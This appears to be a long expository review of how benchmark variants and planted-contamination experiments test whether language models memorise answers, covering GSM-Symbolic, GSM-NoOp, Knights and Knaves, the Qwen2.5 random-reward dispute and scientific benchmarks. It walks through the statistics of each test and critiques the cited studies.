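One way to test the 8-point gap is to compare the 50 set scores with the fixed figure of 90%. The set scores have a standard deviation of √(40 × 0.55 × 0.45) ≈ 3.1 points, so their average has a standard error of 3.1 / √50 ≈ 0.44 points. The gap is 18 times this standard error, but that ratio overstates the evidence because the calculation treats 90% as exact, when it comes from only 100 questions.

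A better method is to compute the gap for each template by subtracting the percentage of variants solved from the score on the original problem (0% or 100%). In this example, the gap is 0 for 60 templates, 45 points for 30 and −55 points for 10. The average is still 8 points, but the standard deviation is 29 points, which gives a standard error of 29 / √100 = 2.9 points across the 100 templates. The average gap is now only 2.7 standard errors from zero, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 2 to 14 points.

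Generating 5,000 variants of each template instead of 50 would barely narrow that interval. Halving it would take about 400 templates. A test with 100 templates like these has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 8 points. Most of the gaps in the GSM-Symbolic table are smaller.

### The dispute over significance

Mirzadeh and colleagues used the first kind of calculation, comparing the 50 set scores with the original score, and found a significant difference for most of the models they tested this way. Researchers usually call a result significant if its p-value, the probability of a gap at least as large as the one observed when there is no real difference, is below 0.05.

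Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov objected in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models* (ICLR Blogposts, 2024) that only 4 of the 25 models showed significant differences under a test that allows for chance in both scores. Three of the four did worse on the variants, and one, Llama3-8b, did better. They lacked results for individual templates, so they could not allow for the correlation between variants.

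Two of those four differences probably come from a mistake in the published table, which seems to have paired the base models' scores on the originals with the instruction-tuned models' scores on the variants. The table gives Gemma-7b and its instruction-tuned version, Gemma-7b-it, the same score on the variants, 25.6%, with the same standard deviation. Four other pairs of base and instruction-tuned models, including the two versions of Llama3-8b, also have identical entries. In the table, Gemma-7b fell from 50.0% on the originals to 25.6% on the variants, and Llama3-8b rose from 61.0% to 74.6%. In the rerun, Gemma-7b went from 48.0% to 47.7%, and Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%.

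Ivanova and colleagues also tested whether the models as a group did worse. They chose seven models from different families or versions, because related models tend to make the same mistakes. The p-value was 0.047 for the largest such models and 0.078 for the smallest, which is weak evidence of a general decline.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues conceded that their results are not significant under these assumptions, but they rejected the assumptions. They argued that someone who understands a school mathematics problem should solve it every time, whatever the names in it, so a model that solves the original should also solve every variant in which only the names differ. They showed that Gemma2-9b doesn't. This is a fair test of reliability but not evidence of recall, because a model that used the right method and made occasional slips would be just as inconsistent.

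Small test sets also cause problems outside this dispute. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* that the usual formulas give error bars that are too small when a test has fewer than a few hundred questions.

### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz and colleagues had their own results for every question, so they could use a mixed model, a statistical method that allows for the differences between templates. Let *p* be the probability that a language model solves a given question from template *t*. The mixed model assumes that

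log[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = *a* + *b* · variant + *u_t*

Here "variant" is 0 for an original and 1 for a variant. The term *u_t* represents how much easier or harder template *t* is than average, and is the same for the original and its variants. The coefficient *b* measures the effect of being a variant after accounting for the template's difficulty.

The result is easier to read as an odds ratio, *e*^*b*. An odds ratio of 0.5 means that the odds of a correct answer are half as high on a variant as on the original. If a model has an 80% chance of solving an original, its odds are 4 to 1, and halving them gives 2 to 1, or a 67% chance of solving a variant.

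To estimate the uncertainty, the researchers drew 100 templates at random with replacement, so that some appeared more than once and others not at all, and refitted the mixed model. They did this 2,000 times for each language model. Because they drew whole templates, they did not count 50 similar variants of one template as 50 separate pieces of evidence.

Eight of the 20 models had a significant drop at a threshold of 0.05. About one in 20 tests meets that threshold when there is no real effect, so Długosz and colleagues also corrected for running many tests. Only phi-2's drop of 20 points remained significant.

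Their conclusion that the drop is much less common than the original paper implied is too strong, because a test based on 100 originals will often miss a real drop of five points. In their own results, 19 of the 20 models scored lower on the variants, and the average drop was 5.3 points. This doesn't prove a general decline, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happen to be slightly easier than their variants, nearly every model will score lower on the variants. Testing more models on the same questions can't solve this problem.

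In the rerun, some models' scores differed from the 2024 figures by more than 20 points. Gemma-2-2b, for example, scored 24% on the original problems, compared with 46% in the first study. Długosz and colleagues suspect that the developers had updated some models since then, and that small differences in the prompts also affected the scores.

### Larger numbers in the variants

The variants might be harder partly because their numbers tend to be larger. Ivanova and colleagues noticed this in the template that Mirzadeh and colleagues printed as an example. In the original question, a child has 62 toys in total, but the template picks a total between 100 and 500, so it can never generate the original question.

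To see how much this might matter, they measured how often two models make mistakes in simple additions and applied the error rates to this template. They estimated that Phi-3.5-mini would get all three calculations right 82.1% of the time with the published ranges, and 86.6% with smaller ranges that include the original values. In the gap equation, this gives *d* = 1 − 82.1/86.6 = 5.2%. Phi-3.5-mini scored 88.0% on the originals, so this effect alone would lower its score to 83.4%, close to the 82.1% it scored on the variants. But the estimate comes from a single template, and for Llama3-8b-instruct the same change of ranges made a difference of less than one point.

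Długosz and colleagues confirmed the shift towards larger numbers in the full set of variants. They then measured the size of the numbers in each question by adding up their base-10 logarithms:

γ = Σ log₁₀(*n*)

For the notebook problem with 3 notebooks at 4 dollars each and a 20-dollar note, γ is 0.48 + 0.60 + 1.30 = 2.38. With 5 notebooks at 6 dollars each and a 50-dollar note, γ is 3.18. The measure excludes fractions and numbers written as words.

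They added γ to the mixed model and tested whether being a variant still mattered. They also had the eight models with significant drops answer by writing a short Python function, which a computer ran, so that the models did not have to do the arithmetic themselves. They tried two prompts for this, and the last column shows the gap with the more structured one.

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio allowing for γ | Still significant? | Gap when writing code |
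|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-2 | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes | 2.2 points |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No | 2.9 points |
| gemma-2b | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No | 2.6 points |
| gemma-2-9b | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes | 0.1 points |
| Mathstral-7B | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes | −1.6 points |
| Llama-3-8B | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes | −0.9 points |
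| gemma-7b-it | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No | 2.4 points |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No | 2.9 points |

After allowing for number size, four of the eight drops were no longer statistically significant, though the drops themselves remained. For gemma-2b, the odds ratio moved only from 0.42 to 0.49, which was enough to raise the p-value from 0.030 to 0.081. Larger numbers clearly explain part of the gap for some models, such as Phi-3.5-mini, but little or none of it for others.

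Mirzadeh and colleagues had argued that arithmetic errors couldn't explain the drop. They extracted the calculations from Gemma2-9b-it's answers and found that 98.9% were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. But even a small difference in accuracy grows over several steps. In a problem with four calculations, the chance of getting all of them right would be 95.7% at the GSM8K rate and 93.4% at the variants' rate, which could account for about two points of the gap.

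The size of the numbers was not meant to affect the difficulty of the problems, but for some of these models it did.

### What happened when the models wrote code

None of the eight drops was significant with the structured code prompt, and the size of the numbers no longer had a significant effect. With a simpler code prompt, only Phi-3.5-mini's drop was significant (p just under 0.05).

Phi-2 changed the most. With the simpler code prompt, its score on the variants rose from 39.7% to 66.6%, while its score on the originals rose only from 60.0% to 63.0%. Długosz and colleagues conclude that phi-2 has trouble with arithmetic but that its reasoning is largely intact.

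That is plausible, but the result doesn't rule out recall. A model that has memorised written solutions may be unable to use them when asked for code. If phi-2 originally solved 40% of the problems by reasoning and recalled answers to a third of the rest, it would have scored 60% on the originals. If code then let it solve about 65% of all the problems but prevented recall, its two scores would be nearly equal, as they were. Arithmetic also may not explain all of phi-2's drop, which remained highly significant after the researchers allowed for the size of the numbers.

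A better test would separate the two changes by letting a model write its solution in words as before and giving it a calculator for the arithmetic. If the gap closed, the arithmetic would be the likely cause.

Długosz and colleagues also reworded the solved examples in the prompt without asking for code. The gap was then no longer significant for gemma-2-9b and Mathstral, although number size hadn't explained it. The only explanation they could find was that these two models were repeating patterns from their training data. Llama-3-8B's gap also stopped being significant, but this was because the model returned many empty answers to the reworded prompts. Its score on the original problems fell from 55% to 21%.

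All 20 models in the re-evaluation are small or medium-sized open models from the 2024 study. Długosz and colleagues left out OpenAI's models because of cost and technical constraints. Their results are a good guide to interpreting GSM-Symbolic, but not to what current models can do.

### Measuring rare failures with 100,000 instances per template

Fifty variants per template are far too few to measure the failure rate of a model that almost never fails. A model that fails on one instance in 1,600 has a 97% chance of solving all fifty. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) therefore generated about 100,000 instances of each of nine templates based on GSM8K. They tested three small models: Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting. Each model answered every question several times, and the researchers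 counted a failure when the majority vote was wrong or tied, which filtered out most random slips.

The remaining failures were concentrated on a few values. In one template, the task is to find how many of a juggler's golf balls are blue, and 82% of gpt-oss-20b's failures on it occurred when the blue fraction was 2/7. In another, someone mixes teaspoons of sugar and cups of water in a given ratio. Qwen failed mostly when the water's part of the ratio was 1, which led the model to convert a cup into 16 teaspoons. Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite had trouble with 35 × 43.

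Kim and colleagues used this pattern to estimate failure rates with fewer runs. Their method first tries values at random and notes which ones lead to failures. It then draws those values more often and repeats the process a few times. At the end, it corrects for the uneven sampling by counting each failure as *P*(*Z*) / *Q*(*Z*) failures, where *P*(*Z*) is the normal probability of drawing a set of values *Z* and *Q*(*Z*) is the new one.

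For example, suppose a template has 20 equally likely values, and the model fails on only one of them, in 1% of the runs that use it. The overall failure rate is 0.05%, so 2,000 ordinary runs would produce one failure on average. If the researchers draw the bad value half the time, they can expect ten failures in 2,000 runs. To correct for drawing that value more often, they count each failure as (1/20) / (1/2) = 0.1, so the estimate is 10 × 0.1 / 2,000 = 0.05%, which matches the true rate. In the best case, Kim and colleagues reached the same precision as ordinary sampling with 156 times fewer runs.

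Kim and colleagues estimated that, on one template, gpt-oss-20b fails on 0.025% of instances and Qwen on 0.061%. An ordinary test would have scored both models at 100%. These rates may not be typical, since they only report combinations of model and template that produced enough failures to measure. Testing a huge number of instances of the nine templates also doesn't show how the models would do on other templates.

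A score gap between original problems and variants with changed numbers can appear without any memorisation if the variants include a value that the model handles badly and the originals happen to avoid it. Researchers can check for this by listing the failures by value before they interpret the average.

### Irrelevant details in GSM-NoOp

The largest score drops in Mirzadeh and colleagues' study came from GSM-NoOp, a set of questions with an added statement that looks relevant but shouldn't affect the answer. In one question, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday. Five of Sunday's kiwis are a bit smaller than average. The correct total is 190, but o1-mini and Llama3-8b both subtracted the five small ones and answered 185.

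GPT-4o scored 63.1% on this set and o1-preview scored 77.4%. Phi-3-mini, which had solved 85% of the original questions, scored 18.0%. Ivanova and colleagues found the drops statistically significant for all 25 models. Mirzadeh and colleagues took the drops as a sign that models turn statements they don't understand into calculations.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested a different explanation, that many of the supposedly irrelevant statements really are ambiguous. Apple had not released GSM-NoOp, so Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 945 usable questions in the same style for the paper. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus then judged whether each added statement was truly irrelevant. For example, GPT-5.5 rejected a statement that three of a basketball player's baskets had later been counted as two points instead of three. That could change the total, which would make the stored answer wrong.

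On the full set, GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed drops like those in the original study. On the questions that passed the audit, the drops were between 0 and 2 points, and none was distinguishable from zero.

The two auditors often disagreed. GPT-5.5 kept 117 questions, or 12%, while Claude Opus kept 36%, so they differed on at least 24% of the questions. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.32, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The drop disappeared with either auditor's selection, which makes the result more convincing, but 117 questions are too few to rule out a real drop of a few points.

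Another problem is that both auditors are language models. They may have labelled a statement as ambiguous because it would confuse a language model. If so, the audit removed questions that models get wrong. GPT-5.5 rejected a statement that an item had been on sale for 12 euros the month before, although most people would ignore last month's price. In the original study, when o1-preview was asked what someone should pay now, it wrongly used last year's lower prices. People would have to judge the statements to settle how many are truly ambiguous.

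Even a real drop on GSM-NoOp would not be good evidence of memorised answers. The added statement makes the problem harder to interpret, so its effect belongs in the *d* term of the equation for the gap. A model that had never seen GSM8K could make the same mistakes.

### Harder mathematics: MATH-Perturb, Putnam-AXIOM and ASyMOB

Strong models can show only a small score gap on school problems, so other researchers have made variants of harder problems. *MATH-Perturb* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2025) uses 279 of the most difficult problems in MATH, a collection of competition questions. It changes each problem in two ways: an easy change, after which the original method still works, and a hard change, after which that method fails.

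A simpler problem illustrates the difference. To find the smallest value of *x*² + 6*x* + 11, the usual method is to rewrite the expression as (*x* + 3)² + 2, which gives 2. Replacing 11 with 13 is an easy change, since the same method gives 4. Requiring *x* to be at least 1 is a hard change. The smallest value is now 18, at *x* = 1, and a model that applies the familiar method without checking will still answer 2.

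On the problems with hard changes, o1-mini lost 16.5 points and Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking lost 12.9. The size of these drops is weak evidence of recall, because the changes were meant to make the problems harder. Wrong answers that follow the original problem's method are better evidence of recall.

*Putnam-AXIOM* (Gulati, Miranda and colleagues, 2025) uses problems from the Putnam competition for university students. It includes 100 variants with different variable names and constants, and a program can generate more. OpenAI's o1-preview scored 41.9% on the originals and 19.6 points lower on the matching variants. If the variants were no harder, *r* would be 22.3% and the model would have recalled the answers to a quarter of the problems it couldn't solve. If it recalled nothing, the new constants would have made it fail on 47% of the problems it could solve. New constants alone seem unlikely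 to have such a large effect, so recall is a more plausible explanation here than in GSM-Symbolic. But o1-preview dates from 2024, and the result may not hold for current models.

Ramanujan Machine, a research group that uses computers to look for new mathematical formulas, built a much larger test called ASyMOB. Its 17,092 problems are integrals, limits, differential equations and other mathematics with no text to interpret. The researchers made most of them by changing a smaller set of original problems. Some variants contain random numbers with a chosen number of digits. Others contain an added expression that equals 1, such as sin²*x* + cos²*x*, which changes how the problem looks but not its answer.

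Success rates fell by up to 70% for some kinds of change. Ramanujan Machine suggests that many models rely on memorised patterns. It is hard to test this with the variants that add an expression, because a memorised answer would still be correct. A model may fail on them because it no longer recognises the problem, or because it can't simplify the longer expression. The researchers could distinguish these explanations by adding the same expressions to newly written problems, which no model can have memorised. If scores fell just as far on those problems, the extra algebra would be the cause.

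The two strongest models, o4-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, lost far fewer points on the changed problems than the others did. Running code made little difference to the strongest models, but some weaker ones gained more than 30% on the changed problems. The weaker models were therefore losing many points to calculations that code could do. Some integrals were too hard for either a language model or conventional algebra software alone, but the software could solve them once a model had simplified them.

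## Experiments that plant or isolate memorisation to check the method

The most direct way to check a variant test is to run it on a model that researchers have deliberately trained on the original problems. The test should show a score gap. Running it on a copy that was not trained on those problems reveals whether the test also gives false positives.

Two rates used to judge medical diagnostic tests also apply here. Sensitivity is the share of contaminated models that the test flags, and specificity is the share of clean models that it clears. Suppose a test flags every model with a gap of more than 5 points. If it flags 40 of 50 contaminated models and 5 of 50 clean ones, its sensitivity is 80% and its specificity is 90%. Raising the threshold to 10 points would cause fewer false alarms but miss more contaminated models.

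A test that detects 80% of contaminated models and wrongly flags 10% of clean ones can still be misleading when contamination is rare. If 10 of 100 models are contaminated, the test would flag 8 of them and 9 of the 90 clean ones, so more than half of the flagged models would be clean.

### Knights and Knaves: training models on known puzzles

In 2024 Xie and colleagues planted memorisation using Knights and Knaves logic puzzles. Each person is either a knight, who always tells the truth, or a knave, who always lies. The solver must work out who is which. If *B_i* means that person *i* is a knight and *S_i* is that person's statement, a solution must make *B_i* and *S_i* both true or both false for every person.

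For example, Ava says "Ben is a knave" and Ben says "Ava and I are both knights." If Ava is a knight, Ben is a knave and his statement is false, which is consistent. If Ava is a knave, Ben is a knight, but his statement is still false, which is impossible for a knight. So Ava is the knight and Ben is the knave. If Ben instead says "Ava is a knave or I am a knave", the only solution is that Ava is the knave and Ben is the knight, so a model that recalls the old answer gets both people wrong.

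A program generates random knights-and-knaves puzzles, and a solver finds every solution. About 30% of random eight-person puzzles have exactly one solution. Another program then replaces one statement, or part of one, and ensures that the new puzzle has a different solution. Four other kinds of variant change the language. They use uncommon names, rename the two roles, reorder the statements, or swap the roles so that knights lie and knaves tell the truth.

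Xie and colleagues trained two models, Llama3-8B and GPT-4o-mini, on 1,000 puzzles of each size from three to eight people, and on 200 two-person puzzles. As a formula, their memorisation score is

LiMem = Acc × (1 − CR) = (solved − consistently solved) / all puzzles

Acc is the model's accuracy, and CR is the share of solved puzzles that it still solves after the change. A model that solves 90 of 100 puzzles, but only 40 of those 90 after the change, scores 50%.

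After training, GPT-4o-mini solved nearly all of its easier training puzzles. Memorisation scores reached about 50% on the eight-person training puzzles, and they were generally higher on training puzzles than on unseen ones. The test therefore detects memorisation after heavy exposure, which here meant 50 passes through the training puzzles for Llama3-8B and five for GPT-4o-mini. The experiment doesn't show whether the test would detect memorisation of a problem that appeared once among billions of web pages in a model's training data.

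The score can also be above zero when a model has memorised nothing. Suppose such a model solves any puzzle, original or changed, with probability *p*, independently each time. It solves the original and fails the variant with probability *p*(1 − *p*), so its memorisation score is 25% when *p* is 0.5 and 9% when *p* is 0.9. Only the excess over the score on unseen puzzles is evidence of memorisation.

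### Memorisation and generalisation grew together

As training continued, Llama3-8B's memorisation score rose, even though the model failed on a smaller share of the puzzles it had solved when they were slightly changed. This can happen because the score also depends on accuracy. For example, suppose a model at first solves 20% of puzzles and fails on 80% of those after a small change, then later solves 90% and fails on half of those. Its score rises from 16% to 45%, although its solutions have become more robust.

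The models also improved on puzzles of sizes they had not trained on. When Xie and colleagues trained GPT-4o-mini on the answers to 10,000 eight-person puzzles, without worked steps, it solved 52% of unseen eight-person puzzles. Its score before training was near zero, and random guessing would solve one in 256. Training on wrong answers also helped Llama3-8B, perhaps because each wrong answer still had some of the roles right, but GPT-4o-mini didn't benefit when all its training answers were wrong.

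The researchers looked for reasoning inside Llama3-8B by fitting a simple classifier to its internal activity on 200 true and 200 false statements about a puzzle. In the middle layers, the classifier separated the true statements from the false ones almost perfectly. They tested it on the same statements they had fitted it to, which makes a high score easier to reach, but the classifier did much worse on the model before training.

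*The Reasoning-Memorization Interplay in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2025) also treats memorisation as a failure to generalise, and attributes the balance between reasoning and memorisation to a single direction in a model's internal activity. *Diagnosing Memorization in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning, One Token at a Time* (2025) scores each token in a model's written reasoning for memorisation. On ordinary tasks, correct answers had slightly higher memorisation scores than wrong ones (0.392 against 0.356). On rarer versions of the tasks, wrong answers had the higher scores (0.468 against 0.443). These differences are small, but they suggest that relying on memorisation can help with familiar problems and hurt with unfamiliar ones.

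### Contaminating clean models to compare benchmark updates

Planted contamination can also show which kinds of variant work best. Writing a new benchmark is expensive, so many researchers prefer to update a leaked one. In *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested 20 update methods on five benchmarks. They kept only the ten models that passed three contamination checks on every benchmark, then trained them on the benchmark questions. Mild training included the questions once, mixed with 20,000 other examples, while intensive training repeated them three times with nothing else.

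Sun and colleagues score each update on two measures:

fidelity = 1 − share of questions on which the clean model's result changes after the update

resistance = 1 − share of updated questions on which the clean and contaminated models' results differ

An update with low fidelity can cause false alarms because it changes the results of a model that has memorised nothing. If resistance is low, contamination still affects the results after the update, so the update may fail to expose it. The measures compare results question by question because overall accuracy can stay the same while individual results change. If a clean model solves questions 1 and 2 of five before the update and questions 4 and 5 afterwards, its accuracy is 40% both times, but fidelity is only 20% because only question 3 has the same result.

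The table gives average results for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions.

| Update | Fidelity | Resistance, mild | Resistance, intensive |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.923 | 0.870 |
| Typing errors | 0.913 | 0.922 | 0.878 |
| Synonyms | 0.906 | 0.924 | 0.902 |
| Six wording and answer-choice changes combined | 0.719 | 0.921 | 0.912 |
| New questions that compare concepts | 0.763 | 0.976 | 0.974 |

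None of the updates that kept a question's meaning significantly improved resistance on all five benchmarks. New questions had high resistance but low fidelity. For example, one original question asks what hydrochloric acid and sodium hydroxide produce. The new version is much harder because it asks how that reaction compares with other acid-base reactions.

None of the 20 updates redraws a problem's numbers and recomputes the answer, so these results don't show that numerical templates fail. Sixteen of the 20 keep the correct answer, so a memorised answer is still marked correct. On GSM8K, where Sun and colleagues tried only updates of this kind, the best one raised resistance from 0.748 to 0.768 under mild contamination.

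Resistance also counts real learning as contamination. Training on known puzzles made the Knights and Knaves models better at unseen ones, and training on GSM8K questions may likewise teach a model to solve more of them. Testing the contaminated models on newly written problems of the same kind would show how much of the change came from learning.

### MemoReason: the same document with real and invented facts

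A model can benefit from familiar subject matter even if it has never seen the test questions. To isolate this effect in *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous topics and wrote 12 questions about each. They then made ten versions of each introduction with invented people, places, dates and numbers.

Rules keep each invented document coherent. If the original reports fourteen casualties, of whom nine were injured and five died, the new numbers must also add up. Dates stay in the same order, and numbers stay close enough to the originals that details such as people's ages remain realistic. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the questions and rules, and 15 people checked them. Almost half of the question-answer pairs needed corrections.

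On reasoning questions whose answers depended on the replaced facts, all nine models scored lower with the invented documents, by 6.5 to 8.1 percentage points, and every drop was statistically significant. On reasoning questions whose answers stayed the same, only three models had a significant drop. Over all questions, Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 95.7% to 92.3%.

When a model failed a reasoning question on an invented document, it gave the recalled answer from the real document in only 1.0% to 3.2% of cases. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that familiarity helps the models, but usually not by letting them repeat a stored answer.

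This check could miss some recall, because a model might remember a real birth year, combine it with an invented year of death, and get an age that matches neither document. The invented names may also be harder to keep track of, regardless of what the model remembers. Documents about real but obscure people would help separate these explanations.

Replacing only some of the facts in a document can make it harder than replacing them all. Accuracy fell as the share of replaced names and numbers rose towards half, then partly recovered as more were replaced. In a half-changed document, familiar names appear alongside claims that contradict what the model has learned about them. That conflict alone can produce a score gap when a template changes a few facts about a famous subject.

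### The dispute over Qwen2.5's mathematics scores

Outside such experiments, researchers have to infer contamination after the fact. A prominent dispute began in June 2025 with *Spurious Rewards*, by Shao, Li and colleagues. The paper studied a kind of reinforcement learning in which a model writes several solutions to a problem, a program rewards the correct ones, and training makes similar solutions more likely. Training with random rewards still raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's score on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points from rewards for correct solutions.

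Shao and colleagues attribute the gain to the training method's limit on how much each update can change the model's probabilities. This limit favours habits that the model already has. One such habit in Qwen2.5-Math is writing solutions as computer code without running it, which tends to accompany correct answers. The share of solutions written this way rose from 65% to over 90%.

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, proposed contamination as an alternative explanation. They gave models the first 60% of each question and let them continue.

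| Model | Test | Completed the question word for word | Gave the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% | 53.6% |
| Llama3.1-8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% | 2.4% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 2.0% |
| Llama3.1-8B | LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0.0% | 1.0% |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had seen MATH-500. The comparisons with another model and a newer test make a false positive unlikely, since guessable wording should have helped Llama too. But the method can miss contamination, because a model may remember an answer without being able to recite the question.

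Wu and colleagues then built RandomCalculation, a generator of arithmetic expressions with up to 20 steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 generated problems and tested it on 300 others. The model improved steadily when trained with correct rewards but did not reliably improve with random ones. They conclude that the random-reward gains on MATH-500 came from memorised answers.

The comparison is imperfect because the two tests differ in more than exposure. MATH-500 has varied competition problems, while RandomCalculation has long sums with many decimal places, and its "correct" reward depends on how close the answer is to the true value. Changing the numbers in the MATH-500 problems would have given a closer match.

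Later papers disagree about the cause of the gains. In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) found similar gains in Llama and QwQ models, and contamination of Qwen-Math can't explain those. They also rejected Shao and colleagues' account. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) attributed the gains to memorisation and claimed to locate the layers through which random rewards activate it.

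Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) challenge the contamination account most directly. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, they used newly generated problems, so the answers can't have leaked. In one experiment, they trained a version of the open model OLMo-2 with random rewards 16 times. Its accuracy rose from 13.5% to 80% in the best run, but the average gain was only 4.5 points. Random rewards can therefore produce large gains without leaked answers, though not dependably. The effect appeared only after OLMo-2 had begun a training stage with more task-focused data, so practice on similar problems may have contributed.

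MATH-500 is a poor test for Qwen2.5 in any case. How much of the random-reward gain came from memorised answers is still unsettled.

### PARAMETR-Bench: publishing problems and waiting for a leak

An independent researcher with a background in particle physics built PARAMETR-Bench to try to observe contamination as it happens. It has four main tasks, each a multi-step analysis of physics data. A seed and a difficulty level determine the images, tables and text files the agent receives. The agent can run code and view images, but has no internet access.

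Such tasks need detailed grading criteria that fit each new set of data. The author writes each criterion once with gaps in it, and the generator fills the gaps from the data it has just created. To pass one criterion, the agent must find a particular galaxy's redshift (how far its light has been stretched) to within a small range of the true value. A language model marks each criterion as passed or failed. The criteria always match the data, but a mistake in the generator would affect both the problem and the marking.

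The developer has published four seeds and the files they generate, hoping that future models will train on them, and has kept another four seeds private. If a later model does better on the public seeds than on the private ones, it has probably learned from the published files.

In May 2026 the developer ran four models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on both sets. This comparison is only a baseline, since the published files can't have affected models that already existed. The developer plans to repeat it with newer models after about a year. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets should already appear in the baseline, so researchers can subtract it from any gap the newer models show.

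With so few seeds, the experiment will probably miss a small leak. Each set has 16 task instances, four for each task. They yield about 1,900 pass-or-fail marks per model, but these marks are not independent, since an early misreading can spoil every later step. If scores on instances of the same task have a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two sets' mean scores has a standard error of 20 × √(2/16) ≈ 7 points. The test then has an 80% chance of detecting a true gap of about 20 points.

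### When training on the test leaves no gap

Even a large experiment might find no gap, because a model can train on test questions without memorising the answers. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, trained copies of Qwen2.5 on either a benchmark's training questions or its test questions, and then ran both on the test. They define the "oracle performance gap" as

OPG = (score after training on the test − score after training on the training set) / score after training on the test

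With reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 74.0% on the MATH test whether it had trained on the test set or the training set. On GSM8K, it scored 91.9% after training on the test set and 91.7% after training on the training set. With supervised training, in which the model learns to reproduce given answers, it scored 64.2% on MATH after training on the test set and 42.0% after training on the training set, an OPG of 35%.

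Chen and colleagues infer that these benchmarks can no longer measure how well reinforcement learning generalises. Another explanation is that this kind of training gives a model little to memorise, because it rewards the model's own attempts and never shows it a correct solution. Training on a tenth of the MATH training questions raised the score almost as much as training on all of them, which suggests that the model learned something general, such as how to present its answers. The supervised results are also a doubtful comparison, because both scores are below the 68.8% the model scored before any training.

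In a further experiment, Chen and colleagues tested how far the gains carried over. They grouped problems by meaning, trained a model on 2,000 similar ones, and tested it on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training set. Compared with the untrained model, the 7-billion-parameter version gained 7.25 points on the closest set, but the gain shrank with distance and became a loss of 2.5 points on the farthest. The 3-billion-parameter version went from a gain of 2.25 points to a loss of 3.75. The steady decline in both models is fairly convincing, but the final losses are not, since each amounts to only two or three problems out of 80.

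In the counterfactual test, each problem states a false rule that the model must follow. One puts addition before multiplication, so 2 + 3 × 4 equals 20 instead of 14. The 7-billion-parameter model's score fell from 74.8% on ordinary problems to 41.2%, and the smaller model's fell from 64.2% to 36.0%. Three reviewers judged about 95% of a sample of the altered problems to be solvable, so faulty problems can explain only a small part of the drop.

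Chen and colleagues overstate their findings when they call this definitive evidence that the models recite instead of reasoning. They give an example of the error but don't report how many wrong answers followed the usual rule. They also give no scores for the models before training, so the weakness may not have come from reinforcement learning.

### Training on the generator

Equal scores on published and fresh instances don't prove that a model's training was clean. If the generator is public, a developer can produce millions of instances and train on them, as some developers do with synthetic lookalikes of ARC puzzles. The model may then do equally well on every seed, including private ones it has never seen.

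Some of the experiments above did this openly. Wu and colleagues' model improved on new RandomCalculation problems after practising on others from the same generator, and GPT-4o-mini learned to solve unseen Knights and Knaves puzzles. A comparison of old and new draws would not necessarily reveal this practice. It takes a test outside the template to show how narrow the learned skill is:

| What the model has learned | Published instances | Fresh draws | Problems outside the template |
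|---|---|---|---|
| Particular answers | High | Low | Low |
| A method for this template | High | High | Low |
| A general method | High | High | High |

The models trained on Knights and Knaves fit the second row in one respect. When Xie and colleagues swapped the roles, so that knights lied and knaves told the truth, accuracy fell almost to zero, even though a solver only had to exchange the two labels. Xie and colleagues suspect that the models ignored the new definition because they associate knights with honesty, so the failure may come partly from the ordinary use of these words and not only from the training puzzles.

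Benchmark authors can guard against models training on the generator by publishing some templates and keeping others private. This makes the comparison less precise, because two templates are less likely to be equally hard than two seeds of one template. As with other score gaps, a model that has never trained on the generator can serve as a control.

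## Scientific agents tested on unseen equations, shifted coefficients and altered laws

Designers of scientific benchmarks can withhold whole equations during development, or change a law of physics and simulate the result, and still use a program to compute the correct answer. But scientists are expected to know the standard equations, so these tests have to separate useful background knowledge from recalled answers and from programs that fit only the practice cases.

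### One case in RSI-PDEbench

A partial differential equation (PDE) relates the rates at which a quantity changes in space and time. The heat equation, for example, is

*u_t* = *D* · *u_xx*

Here *u* is the temperature at position *x* and time *t*, *u_t* is how fast it changes, and *u_xx* measures how sharply the temperature profile curves. The coefficient *D* sets how quickly heat spreads.

*RSI-PDEbench* (Lu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,001 cases, built from 42 templates, in which an agent's program must work out which equation lies behind some measurements and then solve it. In a simple case of this kind, a rod of length 1 has both ends at temperature 0 and starts with the temperature sin(π*x*). The hidden equation is the heat equation with *D* = 0.1.

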